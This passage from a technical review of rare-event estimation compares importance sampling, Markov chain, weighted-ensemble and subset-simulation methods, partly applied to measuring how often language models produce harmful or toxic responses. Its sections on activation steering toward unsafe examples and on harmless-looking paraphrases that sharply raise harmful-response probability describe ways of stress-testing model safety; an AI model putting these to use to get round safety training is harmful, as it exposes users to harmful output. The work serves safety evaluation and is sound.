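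Practical methods therefore use a cruder signal. Yang and colleagues argue for keeping this signal separate from the definition of the event. The event can be any yes-or-no rule, and the program applies it only when counting failures. The signal only has to guide the search in a useful direction. For the agent that deletes data, it could be the probability of issuing a delete command. Some of the resulting runs would be harmless, for example because the agent lacks permission, but these count as zero in the final tally and only waste samples. A signal that doesn't cover one of the ways to fail is much worse, because the weights then become very uneven.

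### Steering the activations

Angell and colleagues make harmful responses more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. The vector is the average activation at one layer over a set of unsafe examples minus the average over a set of safe ones. Three settings control the proposal: the strength of the steering, the share of the original model's probabilities mixed in at each token, and the number of tokens after which the original model takes over. After that, the proposal matches the original model, so each remaining token contributes a factor of 1 to the weight.

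They choose the settings by the cross-entropy criterion, using harmful responses drawn under random settings. They need only a tenth of the requests to do this, and then use the same proposal for every request to a given model.

With 1,000 draws per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. The method reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 draws can reportedly estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. But the evidence is weak for probabilities this low, because the comparison leaves out requests for which the event never appeared in the 10,000 ordinary responses. An event with probability 10⁻⁴ appears on average once in that many responses, and a request with exactly this probability has a 37% chance of being left out. If it stays in, the estimate from its ordinary responses averages 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

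Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Another language model paraphrased each request 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, paraphrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to as much as 1.4 × 10⁻³. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner, but it could not check the lowest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹². Estimates for 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. Jones and colleagues based such forecasts mostly on the probability of one specific sentence, whereas these estimates cover any response that the judge classifies as harmful.

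### Rewriting responses from a random cut

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain whose states are whole responses. At each step, the program cuts the current response at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. In the long run the chain visits each response in proportion to

original probability × exp(β × score),

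where a positive β favours high scores and a negative β low ones. This is much like the gradual levels of neural bridge sampling. The program runs the chain at ten strengths of β in each direction, starting with the weakest, and combines all the samples into one estimate of the score's distribution.

The experiment used TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Each response continued a fixed opening for 100 tokens and received two scores. One was a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length, and the other was the logarithm of the response's own probability. The chain generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary responses contain, but it reached scores with probability densities orders of magnitude lower than could be measured from that many ordinary responses. Some of the least readable stories repeated one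 syllable dozens of times, yet the model still assigned them a high probability.

Nobody has measured these tail probabilities by another method. When Dorman and colleagues used only the first half of each run, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full size, and they conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The method needs only the model's responses, so outsiders could apply it to a model whose weights are secret.

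### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues build the proposal by changing the model's weights. The changed model is still a language model, so one set of changes adjusts the probabilities after every possible text at once. They train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones alone. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw 128 responses from the current proposal.
2. For each response, calculate a signal that rises as the event gets more likely, and a penalty for departing from the original model.
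3. Adjust the added weights to increase the average of the signal minus λ times the penalty.
4. Raise λ if the importance weights are too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.

After 300 steps, or 38,400 responses, training stops. Fresh responses from the finished proposal then give an ordinary importance sampling estimate.

In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, the event is that a chosen token appears anywhere in the response. The signal is the logarithm of the probability that the proposal gives this token as the next one, averaged over all positions. The model gives every token a probability at every position, so the signal is informative even if the chosen token never appears. It is also differentiable, so the program can calculate how each added weight affects it. The weighted cross-entropy method can only reinforce responses it has already drawn. When Yang and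 colleagues tried it with the same kind of added weights, it made three test events only 1.4 to 9 times more frequent.

The penalty at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposal's next-token distribution to the original model's. It is large when the proposal concentrates on a few continuations that are unlikely under the original model. This concentration shows up in the responses drawn from the proposal. A penalty on the variance of the weights would seem more direct, but most of that variance comes from responses drawn so rarely that a batch of 128 usually misses them.

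To see what λ has to balance, let r be the share of the proposal's draws that fail, and let e be the effective sample size of the failing draws divided by their number. Yang and colleagues' formula for the variance then simplifies to a relative variance per draw of

1/(r × e) − 1.

For the normal variable that fails above 6, the proposal with mean 6 had r = 0.5 and e of about 0.25, which gives 7, as before. If λ is too small, r grows but the proposal concentrates on a few phrases and e falls sharply. If λ is too large, the event stays rare. The program therefore sets λ from the effective sample size. Until a tenth of the batch fails, it computes this size from the weights of all 128 responses and targets 0.5% of the batch. After that, it uses only the failing responses and targets e = 0.1.

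### Results on more than 300 events

The tests covered 319 events, 246 of them single tokens with probabilities between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. GPT-2 Small continued "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2 wrote 10 tokens.

Yang and colleagues measured how many responses each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For an event of probability p, plain Monte Carlo needs about 3/p responses, just enough for a 95% chance of at least one hit. For ten-token responses and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, plain Monte Carlo needed 87 million responses on average, and the trained proposal needed 349. Training the proposal took another 38,400 responses, for a total of about 38,700, which is about 750 times smaller than 1/p.

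Including training, the gain in computing time for these events was 1,750 with 10 tokens, 1,660 with 30 and 949 with 50. It stayed above 800 at every plotted tolerance, down to a factor of about three. The median gain over all 80 combinations of event, model and length with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ was 5,670.

The estimates are still rough. With 128 draws from the finished proposal, the error that 95% of estimates stayed within averaged a factor of 15 for events with probability below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small. This is larger than the error expected from the program's own diagnostic. If 30% of the draws fail and e is 0.1, the relative variance per draw is about 32, so 128 draws should give an error of about 50%. The true e must often be far lower than the value estimated from the batches, probably because the proposal undersamples some of the ways the token can appear, which this diagnostic cannot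 detect.

The single-token events also provide an unusually good signal, the probability at each position that the target token comes next. To get reference values, Yang and colleagues drew about a million ordinary responses and added up this probability across each one, stopping once the target had appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly p, and every response contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. For the rarest 50-token event, with p = 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, the error was 0.74%. At that rate, about 5,600 ordinary responses would give a 10% error without any training, and the same responses can be used for every token in the vocabulary. They kept this shortcut out of the comparison because realistic failures don't have one. But the search's training signal is the logarithm of the same probability, so the search had information that would be missing for an event like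 deleting data.

Events that combine several tokens are a harder test, and the gains were smaller:

| Event within ten tokens | p | Gain in samples after training | Gain in computing time with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people" in that order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 0.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

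In the last case, the proposal has to cover several orders, which makes its weights harder to control. Training isn't worthwhile for an event as common as one in 10,000, because plain sampling takes less than half the time (first row). In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal for one token and used it for events that also required other tokens, or accepted alternatives. The errors grew as the event moved away from the signal.

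The remaining 63 events used a simple profanity classifier, which gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores. At its strictest cutoff, where the event had probability p = 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ on GPT-2 Small, the trained proposal needed 64 ten-token responses, while plain sampling needed about 35,000. By the paper's timings, however, generating those 35,000 responses takes 160 seconds, less than the 213 seconds it takes to train the proposal.

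### The Markov chain on single-token events

Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' chain on five of the single-token events, guiding it with the same signal they used to train their own proposals. They allowed it 128,000 responses, which took about 1.4 times the total compute for one of their own estimates.

| p | Trained proposal: share of hits | Trained proposal: estimate | Chain: share of hits | Chain: estimate |
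|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The chain found nothing rarer than about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its small moves, since a chain that rewrites the end of one response at a time can easily miss isolated groups of failures. They add that such a chain can pass the usual convergence test without finding a single hit.

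The settings may also partly explain why the chain missed events. The same range of β, from 0.1 to 1, was used for every event without tuning. The score is an average log-probability, so even at β = 1, the bias multiplies a response's relative probability by only 2.7 for each additional unit of score. For the two events the chain found, hits were only 1.7 and 6 times as frequent as in ordinary sampling. A stronger bias might have reached rarer events, but it also makes a chain more likely to get stuck.

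Dorman and colleagues wrote that a chain needs a smoothly varying stand-in to guide it toward events that are absent from almost every response. When they used readability, which changes gradually from one response to the next, their chain went well beyond what ordinary sampling could measure. The two results are compatible if such a chain's performance depends heavily on how smooth its score is and how strongly that score biases the chain.

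### Copying promising beginnings

The weighted ensemble method leaves the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a 1996 technique for simulating proteins, and it is closely related to the splitting that Kahn and Harris used for neutrons. The program writes many responses in parallel, pauses every few tokens, sorts the unfinished responses into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. For example, if a group holds 2 of 1,000 responses, with a total weight of 0.002, and is allotted 100 continuations, the program replaces the 2 responses with 100 copies that each have a weight of 0.00002. In crowded groups, it drops some responses and gives the rest more weight. Liu and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

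The grouping does affect the accuracy. Ideally, each group would contain responses with similar values of h. The first few words of a story seldom show how it will end, so the toxicity classifier's score, which defines the event here, is a poor substitute for h early on. Liu and colleagues therefore group responses by the model's internal activations at first and by the classifier's score later.

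The test case was toxic endings to children's stories written by a model with 33 million parameters. In about a million ordinary responses to one opening, a toxic ending appeared around 13 times, which gives a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 28%. Each method then made 40 estimates, using 14,336 responses for each. The best grouping needed about half as many responses as plain sampling for the same accuracy, a gain of 2.2. Two other groupings that started from activations had gains of 2.0 and 1.0. Using the classifier's score throughout gave a gain of 0.38 and random groups gave 0.18, both worse than plain sampling.

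Liu and colleagues don't report this gain for the two other methods in their comparison, but it can be calculated from the scatter of the estimates. It is about 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' steering, compared with 10 to 20 in the original tests. It is about 0.5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns an approximation to h and uses it to guide the writing. Yang and colleagues tested a version of the twisted method that used their own signal instead of a learned one, and got a similarly low average gain of 0.87 on ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. In both comparisons, the methods that did badly were tested by people other than their developers, and different settings might have helped.

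Liu and colleagues also tested larger chat models with harmful requests, using 1,024 responses per estimate. For the three requests to Llama-3.1-8B in their main results, p was between 0.25% and 4%. The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference values than steering did. But for the two requests with the highest p, plain sampling with the same number of responses would have had an error of only 16% to 19%, about the same as the weighted ensemble's scatter.

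The weighted ensemble method has its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old responses. The change raised the failure probability p from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the weighted ensembles that started from activations were still within about 2% of the reference value. The steered proposal and the twisted method, both tuned to the original event, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had drawn few of the milder responses that now counted as failures.

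### Measured probabilities and automated judges

| Method | Models | Event probabilities | Responses per estimate | Reported gain | Includes learning | What decides the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Unmeasured in the tail | Equivalent of 4.2 million | None given | Nothing to learn | Formula |
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models | Down to about 10⁻⁴ | 500–1,000 | 10–20 | No | Automated judge |
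| Yang and colleagues, single tokens | GPT-2 Small | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 38,400, plus several hundred or more | 949–1,750 | Yes | Exact rule |
| Liu and colleagues, stories | TinyStories-33M | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,336 | Up to 2.2 | Nothing to learn | Classifier |

Only Yang and colleagues could check their estimates against precise, independent values at probabilities near 10⁻⁹. The reference values have errors of 7% to 9% for the rarest events that combine several tokens, and 15% to 18% for ten-token responses at the strictest profanity cutoff. Dorman and colleagues could compare their results with ordinary sampling only for fairly common scores.

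The reference values for the harmful-output tests are counts of responses that a judge or classifier flagged. The estimates use the same judge, so agreement between the two shows that the sampling works but not that the judge is right. If the judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000, an estimate of 10⁻⁴ may reflect only false positives. Yang and colleagues chose artificial events to avoid this problem, because no one knows the probabilities of any set of realistic failures precisely enough to test an estimator at 10⁻⁹.

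## Where the search misses the failure

Most of the searches described so far had a score that improved as they approached failure, and a proposal or population that could cover the important ways of failing. When either is missing, the consequences depend on whether the user wants to find a failure or to estimate p.

### A score that is flat until failure

Suppose a lock has a nine-digit code, so a random guess opens it with probability 10⁻⁹. If the lock shows how many digits are correct after each try, anyone can open it within 82 tries by starting with any code and changing one digit at a time. If it only opens or stays shut, each wrong try rules out just one code.

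No search can get around this, however it adapts. Suppose the possible inputs are divided into 1/p cells of equal probability, one cell chosen at random is the failure set, and the simulator returns a score of zero everywhere else. Every score is then zero until the search hits the failing cell. Because the search chooses each input using only earlier scores, it follows the same sequence of inputs until that hit, whichever cell fails. The first n inputs in that sequence fall in at most n cells, and the failing cell is equally likely to be any of the 1/p cells, so the chance of a hit is at most np. If the search also makes random choices, the bound holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore for their average.

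With a flat score, an even chance of finding a failure thus takes at least 1/(2p) evaluations, or 500 million for p = 10⁻⁹. Plain Monte Carlo takes about 690 million, so even the best possible search saves only a little more than a quarter of them. A flat score also makes it impossible to estimate p reliably with far fewer than 1/p evaluations. The results are almost always all zeros, as they would be for a system with no failures, so no formula can distinguish the two systems.

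The bound covers the worst case, in which nothing is known about where the failures lie. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) treats methods that use only the yes-or-no outcome of each run as a separate class, and these are the methods that remain when the score is flat. Often the score is flat over only part of the input space. If it starts to improve inside a patch with probability one in a thousand, a search needs about a thousand random draws to land in the patch and can then follow the improving score, even if the failures have a probability of one in a billion.

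The main remedy is to find a second signal that varies where the score doesn't, as Yang and colleagues did for yes-or-no events in language models. Another is to reason about the mechanism instead of sampling it, as Wu and Hilton did for SHA-256. Similarly, someone who knows how the lock works can tell that p is 10⁻⁹ even if they can't open it.

### A score that points the wrong way

A score can also vary smoothly and lead to the wrong place. Karl Breitung, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich, collected examples that defeat subset simulation. Breitung (2019), in *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, argues that the method rests on unstated assumptions about the shape of the failure region. The best-known example has two standard normal inputs, u₁ and u₂, and a score g that falls to zero at failure. The score is the smaller of

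g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it,

g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it.

The system fails if u₁ reaches 4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or if u₂ reaches 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. More than 99% of failures therefore come from u₁. Near the origin, however, raising u₂ lowers g₂ ten times as fast as raising u₁ lowers g₁. The slope of g₁ becomes the steeper one only after u₁ passes 3.5, and the slope of g₂ becomes the shallower one only after u₂ passes 2.

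The table shows subset simulation level by level. Each level keeps a tenth of the runs. The values are exact probabilities, not the results of a particular attempt.

| Level | Probability of passing | Passes if u₁ exceeds | or if u₂ exceeds | Share passing through u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50% |
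| Failure | 0.000032 | 4 | 5 | 99% |

Half of the runs that survive the first level are on the way to the main failure region. To pass the second level, they have to go from u₁ = 1.65 to 3.73, while the other half only have to go from u₂ = 1.62 to 2.33. With 1,000 runs per level, an average of 0.95 runs get through on the u₁ side. If the runs were independent, none would get through 39% of the time, and the correlation within chains makes that more likely. When none do, the population moves toward u₂ = 5, and the estimate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low. If three runs get through, their descendants dominate the later levels and the estimate is about three times too high.

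The estimates from repeated attempts therefore fall into two groups. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) plots 100 of them for this function, and they form two separate humps. A larger population fixes the problem but requires many more runs. For a 10% error, about 100 runs have to pass the second level on the u₁ side. That takes about 105,000 runs per level and 480,000 in all, even if the runs are independent. By the earlier formula, subset simulation would need about 16,000 runs for an ordinary problem of this rarity, and plain Monte Carlo needs 3.1 million.

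Breitung also argues that the answer can depend on how an engineer writes the score. Suppose that a system fails if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4. With the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂ as the score, subset simulation gives about the right probability, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaces 4 + u₂ with an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5, which is zero at the same place but nearly flat around the origin, and reports an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The formula as printed should not have this effect. The new term never exceeds 0.5, so it is the smaller of the two unless u₁ is above 4.5, and the method would rank nearly all runs by u₂ and move toward the more likely failure, u₂ below −4. Multiplying the new term by ten would produce the underestimate. Breitung's point still holds, because subset simulation uses only the order of the scores, and rescaling one part of the score can change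 that order, though rescaling the whole score cannot.

Siu-Kui Au, who co-invented subset simulation, had already published a hard case with Yu Wang, in which the runs move in the right direction but are too bunched together to reach the failure region. They advise users to plot the estimated probability against the score and look for a sudden bend. Breitung replies that such a plot generally cannot reveal the geometry behind the other examples. Breitung accepts that more runs would give the right answer, but the user cannot tell from the output that more are needed.

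Other researchers changed the method. *Niching Subset Simulation* keeps separate groups of runs so that one cannot crowd out another. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) divides the input space into parts and fits an approximation to the score in each. On Breitung's function, most of its attempts also estimate too low a probability at first, but the algorithm later returns to the large neglected region and finds the main failures there. Breitung prefers an older approach, in which an optimiser looks directly for the most likely failure points. The optimiser has to start from several places to find them all, so the question of how many there are remains.

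Breitung built the function to break the algorithm, so it doesn't show how often real systems behave this way. At least one engineering formula does behave this way. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) tested a model of how well a vehicle's suspension holds the road, with three random inputs: the stiffness of the suspension, the stiffness of the tyre and the damping. Its score is shaped much like Breitung's function, but with sharper changes of slope, and p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. They ran sequential importance sampling, a method closely related to subset simulation with gradual levels, 100 times. Each run used about 16,500 evaluations, and none produced a failure. Plain sampling with the same total of 1.65 million evaluations would have produced about two failures on average.

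So a misleading score always threatens the estimate, but whether the search still finds a failure depends on where the score leads it. On Breitung's function, it leads to a real failure, but of the rarer kind. That result would satisfy someone who wants any failure and mislead someone who wants the most likely one. In the suspension model, the search found no failure.

### More than one failure region

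The search can miss a failure even when the score accurately measures how close each draw is to failing, if the proposal has the wrong shape. Let X be a standard normal variable, and let failure mean that the absolute value of X exceeds 6, so p is 2 × 10⁻⁹. The cross-entropy method starts with a normal proposal of mean 0 and variance 1, and fits only the mean. The best tenth of its draws are those above 1.645 or below −1.645. Their average is zero by symmetry, so the new mean is zero, the next round repeats the first, and the threshold stays at 1.645 instead of rising towards 6.

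Sampling noise isn't enough to make the method find failures. With 1,000 draws, the fitted mean typically lands about 0.2 away from zero, but the importance weights, which make an estimate possible, correct for the shift and pull the next fit back. Without the weights, a small offset grows by a factor of about 4.4 in the next round because the favoured side supplies more of the best draws. The search soon settles on one side and produces failures in about the fifth round.

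Fitting the variance as well lets the search progress. The standard deviation grows to 2.1 and then 3.7, and the search reaches 6 in the third round. The final proposal needs about 3,800 draws for a 10% error, while a mixture of two normals with means 6 and −6 needs only 690, the same as the one-sided problem. The mixture's advantage is far larger with many inputs, because a wide proposal spreads its draws in every direction. But a mixture needs about as many components as there are failure regions, and Kanjilal and Bect (2026) name several dominant regions as a prominent challenge in practice.

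It is more dangerous when the proposal does move, but to only one region, and the estimate looks precise. A standard method from large deviations theory, which studies how probabilities shrink as events become more extreme, centres the proposal on the most likely failure. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples where this method provably does badly, all involving events that can happen in more than one way. As the event gets rarer, the method's variance can shrink more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, or grow, and it can even be infinite.

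In a slightly changed version of the two-sided problem, the system fails if X is above 6 or below −6.1. The most likely failure is at 6, so the recipe puts the proposal's mean there. After 690 draws, the reported error is about 10%, as in the earlier version with limits at 6 and −6, but the estimate leaves out failures below −6.1 and is about 35% too low. The proposal produces such a failure about once in 2 × 10³³ draws, and each one has a weight of at least 5 × 10²³. The true relative variance per draw is therefore close to 10³³, compared with less than 10⁹ for plain Monte Carlo.

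Choi and Glynn (2025) explain in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that when the sample is too small for a poor proposal, such an estimate is either zero or, in effect, the probability of a smaller event inside the failure region. Here the smaller event is X above 6. The sample variance describes only the error in estimating that smaller event's probability. They also point out that the true variance can be a poor guide to which method to use. In this example, plain Monte Carlo has a true variance 24 orders of magnitude lower, yet 690 plain draws would almost certainly return zero, which is worse than being 35% low.

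Glasserman and Wang's remedy is to assign some of the draws explicitly to the less likely ways of failing. If half of the draws come from a normal with mean −6.1, about 760 draws are enough for a 10% error. Chan and Lai (2007) later took up the same problem in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*. A simpler precaution is to draw part of the sample, for example a tenth, from the base distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so the variance is at most ten times that of plain sampling. But 69 draws from the base distribution will not reach −6.1 either, and the typical estimate is still 35% too low.

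Methods that move a population instead of fitting a proposal can also lose regions. Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a problem with four equally likely failure regions. It found all four in nine attempts, three in 29, two in 11 and only one in the remaining attempt. Losing regions doesn't lower the probability estimate on average in this symmetrical case, although Breitung expects it to. The estimate is the product of the shares of the population that pass each level, and those shares are the same in every region. The estimate becomes less accurate when the surviving regions behave differently from the lost one, as they do in the piecewise function. By contrast, a proposal that misses a region always leaves out that region's probability.

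Kinnear and DiazDelaO designed their niching method to look for every important region before fitting anything. The name comes from evolutionary algorithms, where niching keeps separate groups of candidates alive around different peaks. The method works like this:

1. Start from a random input and climb towards failure with a single Markov chain. After every ten runs, take the best one as the new starting point and its score as the new level.
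2. Record where the climb ended and begin another from a new random input.
3. Reject any point that belongs to a hill the search has already climbed. To check, run the simulator halfway between the point and the earlier end point. If the score there is worse than at both, a valley separates them and the point is on a new hill.
4. When new starting points become hard to find, run a Markov chain from each failure found and fit a mixture to the results, with one component per chain.
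5. Correct the components' shares and estimate p by importance sampling.

They compared it with sequential importance sampling and TUM's improved cross-entropy method, running each 100 times. The table gives the average estimate, then the scatter of the estimates relative to that average. The versions with about 100 inputs replace each original input with a scaled sum of many new ones, which leaves p unchanged.

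| Problem | Inputs | p | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breitung's function | 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ (280%) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ (35%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (7%) |
| Breitung's function | 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (231%) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (10%) |
| Two masses on springs | 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (262%) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ (42%) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ (8%) |
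| Two masses on springs | 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ (310%) | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ (6%) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (12%) |
| Vehicle suspension | 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (25%) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ (4%) |
| Vehicle suspension | 99 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ (382%) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (10%) |

The most worrying failures of improved cross-entropy are the two with small scatter, because a user who repeated the calculation as a check would see close agreement on a wrong answer. On Breitung's function with 100 inputs, the average estimate is almost exactly the probability of the minor region, which is more than 100 times too low. On the springs, the estimates scatter by 6% around a third of the true value.

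Niching took 1,400 to 2,200 evaluations with two or three inputs and 9,000 to 19,000 with about 100, which is similar to the other methods or fewer. It helps less when there is only one important region. On a model of large losses in a loan portfolio, with 252 inputs, it treated one awkwardly shaped region as several and used 36,000 evaluations, compared with 23,000 for improved cross-entropy at the same accuracy. It also stops after about ten starting failures by default, so its estimate would almost certainly be too low for a system with more regions than that. Kinnear and DiazDelaO suggest raising the limit if the number of distinct regions found comes close to it.

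*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) forces the components of a mixture apart during training. The components are normal distributions passed through one shared normalizing flow, which can bend them to fit curved failure regions. The training objective penalizes components that resemble each other, so they don't all settle on the region that is easiest to find. Some training draws come from a broad distribution that keeps exploring elsewhere. The method doesn't need derivatives of the score or any failures to start from. In tests on problems with several regions, curved boundaries and many inputs, Helal and Elvira report that it closely approximates the ideal proposal with fewer training samples and simulator runs. However, the penalty only spreads components over regions the draws have reached, so it doesn't help find a region that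 leaves no trace in the score.

Someone who needs only one failure can still miss a region without harm, but a single proposal centered exactly between two regions, like the one whose mean stayed at zero, produces no failures.

### Many inputs and collapsing weights

The last difficulty can ruin an estimate even when the proposal covers the only failure region and half of its draws fail. Suppose a system has 1,001 standard normal inputs and fails when the first exceeds 6, while the other 1,000 have no effect. A proposal that shifts only the first input's mean, to 6, would need 690 draws for a 10% error. Now suppose noisy fitting has also moved the mean of every other input from 0 to 0.1.

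Each irrelevant input with value x multiplies a draw's weight by exp(0.005 − 0.1x), which is usually between 0.9 and 1.1. With 1,000 such inputs, the logarithm of the product of these factors has mean −5 and standard deviation 3.2, so a typical product is e⁻⁵, or 0.007, although the average is 1. Half of the total weight comes from about one draw in 1,300. A small sample usually contains none of these heavy draws and gives too low an estimate. These factors raise the relative variance per draw from 6.9 to about 170,000, so reaching a 10% error takes 17 million draws instead of 690.

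With 4,000 irrelevant inputs and the same offset of 0.1, half of the total weight comes from one in every eight billion draws. To keep the weights from becoming more uneven as inputs are added, the offset in each input has to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. The highway study limited how far its proposals could move partly for this reason.

The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis puts the number of draws needed at roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. The first input contributes 1.8 to D, and each of the others contributes 0.1²/2, or 0.005, for a total of 6.8. That gives about 900 draws, far fewer than 17 million, because the theorem gives the requirement only on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of the weight fluctuates widely, the exponent needs a margin of several times that fluctuation.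 Here the fluctuation is a little over 3, and a margin of twice that much multiplies 900 by several hundred. A variance criterion requires still more draws, because the variance also includes the effect of very large weights that would seldom appear in a sample.

The theorem also shows that when the sample is smaller than e^D by a similar margin, the estimate almost always falls short of p. Beh and colleagues found an exact condition that closes the gap between the two margins, and also proved that at least a fraction e^(−D) of a proposal's draws must fail. Failures are therefore easy to find when the divergence is small, and they can be easy to find even when it is large. In the example, e^(−6.8) is about 0.001, but half of the draws fail, so a search needs two draws on average to find a failure, regardless of the 1,000 other means. Weight collapse is a problem for estimation, but it barely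 affects a search for failures like this one.

Cross-entropy schemes that fit a full covariance matrix have another limitation. The matrix describes how the d inputs vary together and contains about d²/2 distinct numbers. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) reports that, in the unfavourable case it studies, the accuracy of the fit changes sharply with the number of weighted draws, n. Roughly, the fit is accurate if n is far above d^(1/λ₁) and inaccurate if n is far below it, so a larger λ₁ reduces the number of draws needed.

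A rough argument suggests why. Here λ₁ is the proposal's smallest variance in any direction, and the base distribution has variance 1. A narrower proposal gives its rare draws larger weights, and the largest of n weights grows like n^(1 − λ₁). One such draw can disturb the fitted matrix by about d times its weight divided by n, or d/n^(λ₁), which is small only when n is well above d^(1/λ₁). With d = 1,000 inputs, n must be well above a million when λ₁ is one half and well above a billion when it is one third. The exact threshold also depends on the failure region, and in one of the paper's examples it can lie anywhere between d and d^(1/λ₁).

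The usual remedy is to fit fewer parameters. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses mixtures whose components have a simplified covariance, and combines them with cross-entropy and sequential importance sampling. Subset simulation avoids the collapse because it doesn't use weights.

Two papers from October 2026 derive the proposal's shape from the geometry of the failure boundary. In one, Li and colleagues tested their exponential, curvature-corrected proposal on a randomly disturbed system with 4,000 inputs, for events with probabilities from 0.19 down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. With 100,000 runs, its error fell as the event became rarer, while the ordinary shifted proposal's error grew. A cross-entropy method that adjusted the proposal in only eight directions had a roughly constant error, apart from occasional large outliers.

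Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, prove an error bound that holds for a finite number of inputs and a finite degree of rarity. With N draws, the squared relative error is at most c/N with high probability, where c is a fixed constant. Their method approximates the failure boundary with a quadratic surface and places some draws on the near side of that surface to catch failures that the approximation would miss. The bound requires a smooth boundary and a small enough number of inputs relative to the distance to failure, but the method also did well in tests with more inputs than the theory allows. In examples that included portfolio losses and a diffusion equation, its variance was up to several orders of magnitude lower than that of normal proposals.

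Both guarantees assume a single closest failure point, so neither covers a system that can fail in two equally likely ways. When that assumption is doubtful or the score has no usable derivatives, Li and colleagues suggest subset simulation and similar methods. These typically have no guarantee as strong, and they can follow a misleading score.

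## What the cases share and how far directed search reaches

Every search in the earlier sections used the scores of past runs to choose new ones, but the gains over plain Monte Carlo range from almost nothing to a factor of tens of millions. In the table, the gain is the number of plain Monte Carlo runs needed for the same accuracy, divided by the search's budget. The budget includes learning unless otherwise noted. Many of the figures are calculated from published numbers. The row for the shaken structure is purely a calculation and assumes a moderate correlation within the chains.

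| Case | Event probability | Random inputs | Score | Search budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
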